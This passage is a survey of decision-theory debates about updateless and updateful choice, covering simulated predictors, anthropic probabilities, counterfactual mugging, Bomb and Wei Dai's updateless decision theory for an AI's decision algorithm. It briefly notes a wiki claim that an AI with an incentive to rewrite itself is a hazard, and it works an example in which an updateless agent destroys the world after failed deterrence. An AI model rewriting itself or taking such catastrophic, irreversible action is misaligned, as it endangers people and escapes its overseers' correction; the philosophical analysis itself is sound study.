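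In the full example, the twin chooses twice, forgetting the first choice before making the second, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. The twin therefore runs six simulations. A thirder in the agent's position assigns a probability of 6/7 to being one of the simulations and 1/7 to being the real agent.

Cooper and colleagues prove that a finite number of simulations can represent a dependence function exactly if and only if the function is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. The function above meets this condition because (1 − x) counts as a separate variable. When a dependence function meets the condition, CDT with generalised thirding always allows the policy with the highest prior value.

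Some predictors can't be working from simulations of the agent, even though the probability that they fill the box is a simple polynomial. Suppose the probability is 4x(1 − x), where x is the probability that the agent doesn't defect. The predictor then always fills the box for an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin, and never fills it for an agent that always does the same thing. If it worked from N simulations, it would have to leave the box empty whenever they all defected, because they all defect when x is 0. But N simulations of the agent that tosses a coin will all defect with probability 1/2ᴺ, so the predictor would sometimes leave the box empty for an agent whose box it is supposed to always fill.

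Other results cover more functions by asking for less:

| Dependence function | What simulations can do |
|---|---|
| polynomial with no negative coefficients | represent it exactly |
| any continuous function | approximate it as closely as one likes, by adding more simulations |
| any differentiable function | match the effect of small changes to the agent's current policy |
| discontinuous function | fail in some cases |

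To approximate a continuous function, the other party runs many simulations, notes what share of them cooperate, and responds as it would to an agent that cooperates with that probability. The best policies for these approximate problems approach the best policies for the original one. In the differentiable case, the number of simulations and the way the other party uses them can depend on the policy the agent expects to follow. The agent can then accurately predict the effects of small changes to its policy, which is all CDT needs, though its predictions about large changes may be poor.

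A discontinuous function might describe a predictor that rewards an agent for cooperating with probability 1 but gives it nothing for cooperating with probability 0.999. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a discontinuous function, no reasonable set of beliefs about where the agent is leads CDT to the best policy. They count beliefs as reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, expects its own act to make that copy more likely to act the same way, and gives no credence to situations that can't arise.

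### What the representation leaves open

A simulation model can make the best policy acceptable to a CDT agent without ruling out bad ones. In the twin example, the agent gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only the twin cooperates and 0 if only the agent does. The best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19. CDT with generalised thirding also allows the agent to defect every time, which is worth 2.08, or to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is worth 1.68, the least of any policy.

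An EDT agent that uses generalised double halving would do better here. Every possible course of events includes at least one simulation of the agent, so p is 1, and the agent assumes that all seven copies will follow whatever policy it picks. It therefore compares policies by their prior values and chooses 0.88. This follows from the theorem about game trees, because the simulation model is an ordinary tree in which every copy has the same observation.

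The model also doesn't determine how likely the agent is to be simulated. If three simulations can represent a dependence function, so can four, since the other party can run an extra one and ignore the result. In the original Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, one simulation gives the agent a 1/2 probability of being simulated, and adding an unused one raises this to 2/3. Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT allows the same set of policies in every such model. This is reassuring about the choice, but it makes the probabilities look more like steps in a calculation than beliefs about whether the agent is simulated, since someone who really held those beliefs ought to care whether the probability is 1/2 or 2/3.

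Because of this freedom, their results give only limited support to the view that the bias is an artefact. For a wide range of predictors, the best policy looks right to the agent under some description of the problem, but an agent that faces a questionnaire has no evidence that this description is true.

### A large world

Conditioning also rules out less when the world is large. Suppose there are a thousand planets, each with its own copy of the agent facing transparent Newcomb and its own predictor. The predictors' errors are independent. If the copies are disposed to take both boxes, each has only a 1 per cent chance of seeing a full box, but the chance that none of them sees one is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. That chance is far smaller if they are disposed to take B alone. So p is almost exactly 1 under either policy, and minimal-reference-class SSA rules out almost nothing.

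If the agent wants its copies to do well on average, taking B alone is worth $990,010 and taking both is worth about $11,000, the same as their prior values. SIA gives almost the same values. Under a given policy, nearly the same share of copies see a full box in almost every possible world, so weighting worlds by the number of those copies makes little difference.

An agent that cares only about its own money gets no such help. It sees a full box, and it will be $1,000 richer if it takes both boxes, whatever is happening on the other planets.

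One commenter doubted that size could matter, arguing that if we divide the possibilities finely enough, we can still eliminate all those in which the observer sees something else. But if a single world contains both copies who see a full box and copies who see an empty one, the agent learns from its observation which of the copies it is, and can't use it to distinguish that world from any other. Eliminating "the worlds in which I see an empty box" would mean counting the same world once for each copy and then deleting some of the entries, which is closer to SIA than to the minimal rule.

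The argument assumes that chance works independently on each planet. If Omega tossed a different coin for each copy, about half of them would hear its request, and a policy of paying would leave the copies $4,950 better off on average. But Nesov's coin lands the same way in almost every branch. If it came up tails here, it came up tails for nearly every copy, however many there are.

Suppose that in the heads worlds one copy in a billion hallucinates Omega and its request. Under minimal-reference-class SSA, it matters only whether anybody makes the observation, so this one copy restores the heads worlds to their full weight, and the agent pays. Under SIA, the heads worlds get a billionth of the weight of the tails worlds, and the agent refuses. It's hard to believe that whether the agent should pay Omega depends on someone far away hallucinating.

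Here the size of the universe is a fact, not just a way of describing the problem. Adding planets doesn't change the average prior value of each policy, but an updateful agent would have to find out how large the universe is before deciding whether to take one box or two. A halfer in a universe large enough to contain every observation would learn almost nothing from any of them, as with the calculator that displays "true".

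### Who else is deciding?

In the calculator bet, a large universe causes trouble for an agent that uses SIA, because the agent double-counts the copies that saw "true". A commenter traced the fault to the copies the agent leaves out, which are those that saw "false". With a prior probability of 50 per cent for X, the position of a copy that saw "false" mirrors the agent's, so one would expect that copy to bet on "false" if the agent bets on "true".

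Suppose that copies who see "false" also receive an equivalent offer, and that all the copies decide alike. As in the earlier case where every copy bets on its own calculator, the total winnings are the same whether or not X is true, so updating does no harm. If the agent risks losing L to gain $1, it accepts only when L is less than $99, which matches the 99 to 1 odds that a 99 per cent reliable calculator is right.

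The match between the two groups can also be partial. Suppose that if the agent bets on "true", a fraction r of the copies who see "false" bet on "false", and that none of them would bet otherwise. An agent that is 99 per cent confident of X then values betting, per copy, at

0.99 × (0.99 − 0.01rL) + 0.01 × (0.99r − 0.01L)

| r | Largest loss the updating agent will risk to win $1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | $9,801 |
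| 0.1 | $900 |
| 0.5 | $195 |
| 1 | $99 |

By prior value the limit is $99 for every r. A fairly weak connection with the other group removes most of the error.

In the original bet, though, only copies who see "true" receive an offer. Those who see "false" have nothing to decide, so counting them adds nothing to either side of the comparison. Offering them a bet too makes it a different problem, and an experimenter who wants to exploit the agent can simply leave that bet out.

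Counting more copies can also do harm. In Conitzer's example, White accepts a losing bet only because she takes her choice as evidence of Black's. Counting the mirror-image copies helps in the calculator bet because every possible world contains some of them. But White's average already excludes the world in which Black wakes alone, and widening the group that decides together doesn't restore it.

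Cooper and colleagues describe the general difficulty as a mismatch between the individuals an agent thinks it might be and the individuals whose choices depend on its own. They give the example of twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear different coloured shoes. Each knows which twin she is, but their choices are still correlated. To get the best policy from CDT, they let an agent give credence to being someone whose observation differs from its own. This removes the mismatch, but it requires a twin who sees that her shoes are red to give some credence to being the twin in blue shoes.

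### Two copies and a button

Some of the disagreement may be about what the agent wants. The person who proposed the calculator bet illustrates this with a simpler case. Someone splits an agent into two copies, A and B, who will live in separate but otherwise identical worlds. Each copy has a button. If A presses, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses, nothing happens.

Before the copies learn which of them they are, even a selfish one will press, because it has an equal chance of being either:

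0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.50

Now suppose each copy sees its own letter. B's choice doesn't matter here. A selfish A will refuse to press, because pressing costs it $1 and the $2 goes to B. An A that cares about B as much as itself will press, because together they gain $1. Since both copies exist, this A can fully update on its letter and still press.

On this view, being updateless means caring about copies of oneself that have seen something different, so what to do with an observation is a question about values. This view also explains why an agent would want to make itself updateless in advance. Any two people can gain by promising to look after each other's interests, and two copies who haven't yet diverged are in an unusually good position to agree on fair terms.

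In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz also recommends changing what agents want, but as an alternative to changing their decision theory. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, a woman and her clone each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. If the woman minds the clone's sentence as much as her own, silence is never the worse choice, and it reduces their combined sentence from ten years to two if the clone is also silent. Similarly, someone whose pride makes him prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse to pay, and blackmailers will leave him alone. Schwarz thinks that an engineer building a successful agent for a world like ours would give it CDT and concern for others. Such an agent would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz points out that this situation practically never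 arises.

Changing the agent's values changes the payoffs, so it produces a different decision problem. But standard descriptions often give the payoffs in dollars without saying whose dollars count. If a selfish agent has copies, we can't determine its decision until we know which of them it counts as itself.

### What does it mean not to exist?

The button case is harder if only one of the copies exists. Suppose a coin decides whether the world contains A or B. If it contains B, then B receives $2 provided that A would have pressed. For an agent that sees the letter A, pressing is now a small counterfactual mugging, with p = 0.5, C = −1, R = 2 and V = 0.50. An agent that updates on seeing the letter will refuse to press, even if it cares about everyone's happiness, because it knows that there is no B to benefit.

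The inventor of the case suspects that the problem is the word "exist". In the world that contains B, whether B gets paid depends on what A would have done, so something has to work that out. If it reasons as A does, it will also conclude "I see the letter A, so A exists", and it will be wrong. It is then unclear in what sense that world contains no A, or how an agent that sees the letter A can be so confident about which world it is in.

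The doubt is strongest when the thing that mirrors A does so by reasoning as A would. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* claims that the world where the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. The doubt doesn't refute this, because it concerns whether a given world contains anyone like A, not which world is actual. Putting a reasoner into the B world makes A unsure which world is actual. If A could somehow be certain that its own world was actual, it could agree that the other world would have contained a copy of it and still see no reason to press.

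One way to remove the doubt is to rule out only the worlds where the agent's decision makes no difference. The B world then stays in, because A's choice affects what B receives. On this reading of "I exist", conditioning never changes a choice, because it subtracts the same constant from every option's value and rescales the rest, as in the proof for game trees. A theory of choice therefore doesn't need the update.

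A reader of the calculator bet separated two questions that these cases combine: whether you would help a recent copy of yourself that has since had one different experience, and whether you would help a version of yourself that, on the ordinary understanding, doesn't exist. The reader thought it clearly reasonable to answer yes to both, and possibly reasonable for a selfish agent to answer no to both. An agent who helps only the copies that exist needs a clear notion of existence, which is the notion in doubt. To help only the versions that don't exist, an agent would need some special tie to them that living copies lack.

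Others are content with the ordinary notion. One participant in a discussion of updateless decision theory reported simply not caring what happens in mathematically possible structures other than the actual world. In a separate discussion, of counterfactual mugging, a commenter argued that not caring about one's counterfactual selves is expensive if the agent can place a side bet on Omega's coin before the toss. Take any bet that an agent who would refuse Omega might make, winning X on heads and losing X on tails. An agent who would pay Omega can instead bet X − 5,050 on heads. Its totals are

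heads: 10,000 + (X − 5,050) = 4,950 + X

tails: −100 − (X − 5,050) = 4,950 − X

The agent that bets before the toss ends up $4,950 ahead of the other agent whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the gain doesn't depend on a world that didn't happen. However, to place the bet, the agent must know about the arrangement before the toss, and in Nesov's problem it doesn't. The bet also pays only if Omega predicts that the agent will hand over the $100 on tails. An updateful agent that had placed the bet would still want to keep the $100 when asked, unless it had also bound itself to pay.

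### A father's choice

Schwarz describes a case in which a missing observer is much harder to find. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make him miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and used the same decision theory. If that theory advised against having children, the man would probably never have existed.

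Schwarz uses this case against functional decision theory, on which the man should consider what would happen if the theory recommended procreating and what would happen if it recommended against it. The theory recommends procreating. Updateless EDT does too, if the man's choice is evidence about his father's. Suppose that his life is worth 10 to him without children and 4 with them, that never existing counts as 0, and that his father made the same choice as he does with 90 per cent probability.

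| Policy | p | C | R | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| have children | 0.9 | 4 | 0 | 3.6 |
| remain childless | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Updateful EDT takes the man's existence as given and recommends that he remain childless. Most people would probably agree, so here using the prior value seems to give the wrong answer. Schwarz says of a man already facing blackmail that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," and likewise the son doesn't have the option of never having been born.

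This case has no predictor, and the excluded worlds, where the father stayed childless, contain neither the son nor a simulation of him, so the son knows he isn't in one of them. A participant in a later discussion pointed out that the decision procedure the father and son share still runs at least once, in the father, and runs again in the son only if it recommends having children. We could use this to rewrite the case so that father and son have the same evidence and neither knows which he is. Someone would then make the observation under every policy, as in the versions of Newcomb's problem that involve a simulation.

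But the rewritten case doesn't favour having children. Suppose the father and his child choose alike. If the procedure recommends remaining childless, only the father exists, with a life worth 10. If it recommends having children, both exist, each with a life worth 4. An agent that wants its own life to go well therefore remains childless, and so does one that adds the two lives together, since their total is only 8. In the simulated versions, the extra observer's choice harmed or benefited a real person. Here, the person in the otherwise excluded worlds is the father, who is better off in them.

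The same participant also argued that if the son is certain to choose as his father did, his existence implies that he will have children. Then p is 0 for remaining childless, and the conditional value of that choice is undefined, as it is for someone who sees a full box and considers defying a perfect predictor. If there is any doubt that the son will match his father, the two values are both defined and differ again.

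The table has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. The traveller pays in the city because being disposed to pay makes her more likely to get there, and the son has children at a loss to himself because being disposed to do so makes him more likely to be born. Many people think that the traveller should pay but that the son should remain childless. A traveller left in the desert will soon die, whereas no one is worse off if the son is never born. To compute V for the son, we have to assign him a value for a world in which he doesn't exist, and the recommendation depends on that value. With the other numbers fixed, V is higher for having children if never existing is valued at less than 3.25, and higher for childlessness if it is valued at more.

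## What could replace conditioning on the observation?

Anyone who wants agents to choose by prior value must also explain how agents should use their observations. An agent that ignored its observations would have to carry an umbrella either every day or never. It needs a way to base its action on how the sky looks while still taking into account the worlds where the sky looks different.

### Choosing the whole policy

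Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm receives all its memories and sensory data as input and must return an output. It has preferences about how certain programs run, which represent the ways the world might be. For each output it could return on this input, it works out how all the programs would run, then picks the output with the highest expected payoff.

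The algorithm never sets a program's probability to zero. If a program doesn't call the algorithm with this input, and nothing in the program depends on the output, the program adds the same amount to the value of every option, so the algorithm can ignore it.

According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai published the post on 13 August 2009, five months after Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging. The post works through Nesov's case, where the algorithm pays Omega. It doesn't use the name "updateless decision theory", which came later.

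Dai's second example shows how an AI can still learn in the ordinary way. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time, and before each draw the AI states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn.

Suppose the first ball is red, and let q be the AI's answer in that situation. Half of all possible orders begin with red. Of these, 4/9 continue with red and 5/9 with white, so q contributes

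½ × [4/9 × log q + 5/9 × log(1 − q)]

to the average score. This is highest at q = 4/9, which is also the answer an agent would get by conditioning on the red ball. The orders that begin with white are still in the average, but q has no effect on them. The same calculation works at every later draw. An AI that follows the best policy scores −7.98 in total whatever order the balls come in, while one that always answered one half would score −10. So the AI learns from the balls in the sense that its answers follow the evidence, although it has never struck out an order.

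Dai's first version chose an output for one input at a time. This causes trouble when copies with different inputs have to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees the letter A, another sees B, and they win $10 if one goes left and the other goes right. The best output on A depends on the output on B, and the algorithm has no fixed answer for B to rely on. In February 2010 Dai published a correction, under which the algorithm chooses its outputs for all inputs together. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the corrected rule as

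EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

where f is a policy, E is a way the programs might run, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm implements f. The algorithm finds the policy with the highest EU and returns whatever that policy prescribes for the input it has received. As McAllister notes, the calculation makes no use of the input, so the algorithm can do it once and remember the result.

If M(f, E) is the probability of E conditional on f, the result is updateless EDT. Dai leaves M to a "mathematical intuition" that estimates what would follow logically if the algorithm gave a certain output, but he doesn't say how it works. The choice of M matters because updateless EDT removes only the errors that come from the observation, such as leaving out worlds or counting copies twice. It still treats the agent's choice as evidence about things the choice doesn't affect. Soares and Fallenstein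 describe an agent that is almost certain to take a poor act and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had struck it. Conditional on taking the best act, it expects to find itself damaged. Choosing a policy before making any observation doesn't help, because choosing the best policy would also be evidence of damage.

### Beliefs as a by-product

The person who proposed the calculator bet reaches updateless EDT by a different argument. Two steps count the copies: updating on the observation, and adding up the results of everyone who chooses alike. The second step is part of EDT itself, so the agent should drop the update.

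On this view, the usual arguments for updating never supported doing it before the EDT calculation. They show at what odds an agent should bet, either by counting the observers who would see the same thing or by constructing Dutch books. If a belief is a willingness to bet at certain odds, then beliefs are a result of the EDT calculation rather than an input to it. In the calculator bet, an updateless agent that sees "true" will risk up to $99 to win $1. We can describe it as 99 per cent confident of X, but it used a probability of 50 per cent for X throughout its calculation. Principles such as a preference for simple hypotheses still constrain that starting probability.

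This makes belief depend on what the agent wants and which bets it could make. Someone who reads "true" on a reliable calculator seems to learn something about X even if nobody will ever bet on it. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects the view for this sort of reason, since it holds that credences shouldn't be judged by the results of betting on them.

Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory applies updateless choice to problems like Sleeping Beauty. An agent keeps the prior probabilities of the worlds and chooses as though it were deciding for everyone whose decision is linked to its own. EDT treats such a link as evidence, whereas Armstrong argues that some links are self-confirming, so if the agents all believe their decisions are linked, they are. The agents can therefore create the link by openly promising to act on it.

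Suppose an event has a probability of one quarter, and if it happens, someone makes eight extra copies of the agent. The agent and any copies then each choose between a bet that pays a dollar if the event happened and a bet that pays a dollar if it didn't. An agent that cares about the total of everyone's dollars values the first bet at ¼ × 9 = 2.25 and the second at ¾ × 1 = 0.75. An agent that cares about the average values them at 0.25 and 0.75. The agent that cares about the total bets like a follower of SIA, and the one that cares about the average bets like a follower of minimal-reference-class SSA. Both give the event a probability of one quarter, so the dispute over how to weigh worlds has become a dispute over how to add up people's interests.

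A selfish agent may find that dispute no easier to settle. Suppose a driver rescues every traveller who would pay and 1 per cent of those who wouldn't. If a traveller in the city wants the best average outcome for travellers who get there, she should refuse to pay. If she also counts those still in the desert, she should pay. These are the same answers that followed from C and V in Parfit's hitchhiker, so a theory that leaves the choice to her values doesn't settle which of the two she should use.

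### A smaller update

An agent that doesn't want to give up updating could use the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with a minimal reference class. An EDT halfer avoids Briggs's bets but not Conitzer's, which only require that the agent get different but "symmetric" information on different awakenings, such as seeing a white room on one and a black room on the other. In transparent Newcomb, if no simulation or distant copy of the agent sees a full box B, an agent who sees that the box is full still excludes the worlds where it is empty, and takes both boxes.

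The smaller update also has no clear purpose. In an ordinary game tree, it never changes the best choice. Elsewhere it may change the choice, but doing so can only lower the prior value. A commenter on the calculator bet worked out how well EDT does with this rule, then called the update unnecessary and strange. The commenter took Conitzer's Dutch book to show that EDT should not be combined with updating on observations at all. The update is useful to someone who conditions because she thinks it gives her true beliefs, but in a large universe she learns almost nothing from the minimal rule.

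### Committing in advance

A third remedy changes the agent's options but not its beliefs or decision rule. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that an agent following either CDT or EDT would see the value of agreeing to Omega's request if asked before the coin toss.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, by Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, includes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. With an opaque box, an EDT agent doesn't sign, because it will take one box anyway. With transparent boxes, it has a reason to sign. If it has signed and sees that box B is full, taking both boxes would bring $999,000 after the fine, so it takes only B and gets $1,000,000. If the predictor foresees this with 99 per cent accuracy, the expected value of signing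 is 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $300,000 = $690,000, compared with $11,000 without signing. An updateless agent expects $990,010 without a contract.

The agent must sign the contract before it looks, because once it has seen the million, the contract can only cost it money. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has no chance to sign beforehand, because it first hears of the arrangement after the coin toss.

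An updateful agent could try to prepare for such cases by picking the policy that looks best to it early in life and resolving to follow it from then on. If the resolution held, it would cover coins that nobody has yet thought of tossing, but not anything the agent had already learned. By rewriting itself this way, the agent would become an updateless one whose prior was fixed on the day of the change, and it would refuse to pay for a coin whose result it knew by then. The wiki entry adds that an AI with an incentive to rewrite itself is a hazard, because self-modification is inherently risky.

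*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that an agent doesn't need contracts if it cares about something like cooperating with its past self. The post treats this as separate from decision theory and claims that it makes the same recommendations easier to accept. The idea fits the traveller in the city well, since she remembers wanting to be someone who pays. It is a weaker fit for Nesov's problem because no past self of the agent had a view about Omega's coin, so the agent would have to cooperate with a hypothetical past self who was asked about it.

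### Conditioning on the policy instead of the act

Everitt, Leike and Hutter extend EDT to an agent that acts many times, and find two natural ways to do it. Let h be the history of everything the agent has done and seen, a its next act, e the next thing it will see, and u(e) the payoff from e. The two values of taking a after h are

action-evidential: Σₑ μ(e | h, a) × [u(e) + value after h, a, e]

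policy-evidential: Σₑ μ(e | h, a, π′) × [u(e) + value after h, a, e]

where μ is the agent's probability distribution and π′ is what its policy prescribes for all later steps. An action-evidential agent asks what its next act indicates. A policy-evidential agent also asks what it can infer from its plans for later, including plans for situations that may never arise. For the last act there is no "later", so the two values coincide.

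The paper's example involves a parasite that makes people fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later come across a kitten. Policy-evidential and action-evidential agents would both refuse to stroke the kitten, since stroking it would be a sign of infection. The policy-evidential agent takes this plan as evidence from the start that it is probably healthy, so it doesn't go to the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't draw that conclusion until it meets a kitten, so it goes to the doctor.

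Both definitions condition on h, so neither removes the selection of worlds by past observations. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look into the opaque box, both agents avoid looking because they know they would take both boxes afterwards. The paper counts this avoidance as a failure because it judges theories by how much utility they get, and the winning move is to be indifferent to looking and take one box.

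The policy-evidential agent does no better, because its definition requires the policy to be time-consistent, which means that the act it prescribes after each history must be the best one by the value computed after that history. Before looking, the agent knows that a policy of leaving box A behind is evidence that box B is full. But after it has seen a million dollars, the best act is to take both boxes, so the requirement rules that policy out. Everitt, Leike and Hutter use the same requirement to rule out a less sensible plan, in which the agent tries to make rain less likely by resolving to do something wildly improbable if it rains. The plan fails the requirement because the agent would not carry it out.

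To get updateless EDT from their definition, we would have to compute the policy-evidential value once, before any history, and drop the requirement that the agent still approve of each act when the time comes. Moving from acts to policies doesn't by itself fix the errors in transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging, because they come from what the agent has already conditioned on, and the move only changes what it conditions on in the future.

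### Paying for worlds that are not actual

Updateless choice violates the philosopher William MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs: when an agent is certain what each option would bring, it should choose the one that brings the most. Schwarz reasons similarly about transparent Newcomb, where he thinks it is rational to take both boxes because doing so guarantees $1,000 more. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, but he doesn't think this makes their choice rational.

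The violation can be harmful. Suppose aliens will invade only if they predict that an agent won't respond by destroying the world, and that their predictions are 99 per cent accurate. Let freedom be worth 10, life under the aliens 2, and destruction 0. A policy of destroying the world if invaded is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, and a policy of surrender is worth 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.08, so the updateless agent adopts the first. If the aliens invade anyway, it destroys the world, although it knows that deterrence has failed and that surrender would be better for everyone alive.

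Another variant of counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with a digit of pi that the agent doesn't know. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $1,000. If it is even, Omega gives $1,000,000 to an agent that would have paid had it been odd. With even odds on the digit, paying has a prior expected value of $499,500. When the digit turns out to be odd, an updateless agent that started out unsure of it still pays, even though the world in which it would receive the $1,000,000 is logically impossible.

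In 2019, MacAskill published a case against this way of choosing, called Bomb. The agent sees a bomb in the left box, which is free, and can pay $100 to take the right box instead. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. Suppose the agent values its life at $10 million and would take the left box if it saw no bomb there.

| On seeing the bomb | p | C | R | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
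| take the left box | 10⁻²⁴ | −10,000,000 | 0 | −10⁻¹⁷ |
| take the right box | almost 1 | −100 | 0 | −100 |

An agent that chooses by prior value should take the left box and die, even if it values its life at up to 10²⁶ dollars. An updateful EDT agent instead pays the $100, at least if the predictor's calculation contains no observer who also sees a bomb.

Supporters of updateless choice reply that an agent with this policy will almost never see a bomb. Out of a trillion trillion such agents, about one dies and the rest save $100 each, whereas nearly every agent with the other policy has to pay. They are right about the two policies, and this is a good reason to want the first one before looking. But an agent that sees the bomb knows that it is the one that will die if it follows the policy.

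The case also relies on extraordinary trust in the predictor. Suppose that before looking, the agent thought there was some small chance that the story was false and the left box would contain a bomb whatever the agent was going to do. If this chance is more than one in 100,000, the policy of taking the left box loses more than $100 on average, so the updateless agent takes the right box too. Few people could honestly put the chance that low. This makes Bomb less worrying as a guide to how an updateless agent would behave, but it doesn't answer MacAskill, who stipulates that the agent knows the predictor's error rate.

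### Which prior?

The updateless agent's answer in Bomb depended on what it believed before it saw anything, and nobody has said how to determine what those beliefs should be. We could use the agent's opinions from an earlier date, but a person's childhood opinions may have been foolish, and there is no obvious reason to let them govern her now. Sometimes no earlier date would work. An agent that pays Omega when a digit of pi is odd must reason as if it knew Omega's rules but not the digit. If it learned the digit at school and the rules only yesterday, it was never in that position.

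One participant in a discussion of updateless decision theory compares choosing the agent's starting beliefs to choosing a prior in Bayesian reasoning, since both have to start somewhere, and suggests freezing one's beliefs at some past moment. The comparison holds only partly, because two Bayesians with different priors will often come to agree as evidence accumulates, whereas an updateless agent keeps using its original weights for the worlds in every decision. In Nesov's problem, an agent that started with even odds and one that started out sure of tails will still disagree however much evidence they get about how the coin fell.

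Dai suggests that, by default, the algorithm should care about every structure that exists mathematically, since we can't rule out that all of them exist physically. This avoids choosing a moment, but he acknowledges that it requires a general account of uncertainty about mathematics and a way to translate human preferences into preferences over mathematical objects.

One proposal for a narrower starting point, made in a discussion of the imperfect driver who rescues some travellers at random, was to average over everyone who would make the agent's observation under at least one of the available options. A traveller in the city would then include those whom the driver would have rescued only if they were going to pay, so she would pay. But an option nobody would choose can affect the average. In the example that led to the proposal's rejection, option A gives the people concerned an average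 of 3 and option B gives them 4. Adding a button that causes a catastrophe brings in one more person, who would make the observation only if the agent pressed it. The averages become 2 and −333, so adding the button makes the agent switch from B to A, even though it would never press the button.

### Does the argument forbid updating on proofs?

A less drastic position is to stay updateless about observations but update on calculations. An agent that does this always gains by thinking clearly, whereas one that is updateless about everything may have to act as though it had not finished a proof. The agent that updates on calculations will refuse to pay Omega for the digit of pi, but the commenter who proposed this compromise accepted this because such cases are probably rare.

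Another commenter on the calculator bet used an example, revised in April 2026, to argue that the compromise fails. In the example, Y₁ and Y₂ are independent mathematical statements, each with probability one half, and X is the claim that both are true. Half of the agent's many copies try to prove Y₁, and the other half try to prove Y₂. Each copy has time to try only one statement, and succeeds if that statement is true.

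Suppose the agent proves Y₁ and gives X a probability of one half. Every copy has found a proof if X is true, but only half have if X is false. The agent takes its choice as evidence of what all the successful copies choose, so it thinks twice as much is at stake if X is true. It will therefore risk up to $2 to win $1 on X. By prior value, it should risk no more than $1. The four combinations of truth values are equally likely. For each pair of copies, one working on each statement, the bet wins $1 twice when both statements are true and loses once in each of the two cases where exactly one is true.

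In May 2026 the commenter added a pair of bets that exploits the agent. The agent accepts the first bet before it attempts its proof and the second after it succeeds.

| | Its statement is false | Its statement is true, X is false | X is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proof | 0 | +1.10 | −1.00 |
| After the proof | no bet | −1.20 | +0.70 |
| Total | 0 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

The agent can at best break even. The commenter still thought the argument against updating on proofs was weaker than the one against updating on observations. Buy and copy, in which an agent fills the winning worlds with copies of itself, didn't seem to have a version for proofs, and partial proofs of this kind come up less often than unreliable evidence. Someone else asked whether a person who gives up updating may still learn mathematics and think of new hypotheses, or must keep those opinions fixed too. This matters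 in practice because an updateless agent has to do mathematics to find the best policy, and it needs to know which of its results it may use.

Someone pointed out in reply that the example is almost exactly Conitzer's Dutch book. Proving Y₁ corresponds to waking in the white room, proving Y₂ to waking in the black room, and X to the case where both Beauties wake. The argument doesn't require the statements to be mathematical. If we replaced them with claims about two physical constants, and the proofs with two conclusive experiments, the agent would accept the same losing bets.

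According to the reply, the result depends on which agents the bettor counts as correlated with itself. Suppose an agent has proved Y₁, and that if it bets, a fraction r of the copies who have proved Y₂ bet too. It will then risk up to 1 + r dollars to win one. If r is zero, the agent decides only for the copies who proved Y₁, so it bets at even odds and updating on the proof does no harm. If r is one, it bets at two to one, because it has ruled out the worlds where only Y₂ is true and the other copies bet alone and lose. In the calculator bet, counting more copies as correlated instead made the agent more cautious, provided that the copies who saw "false" had a bet of their own.
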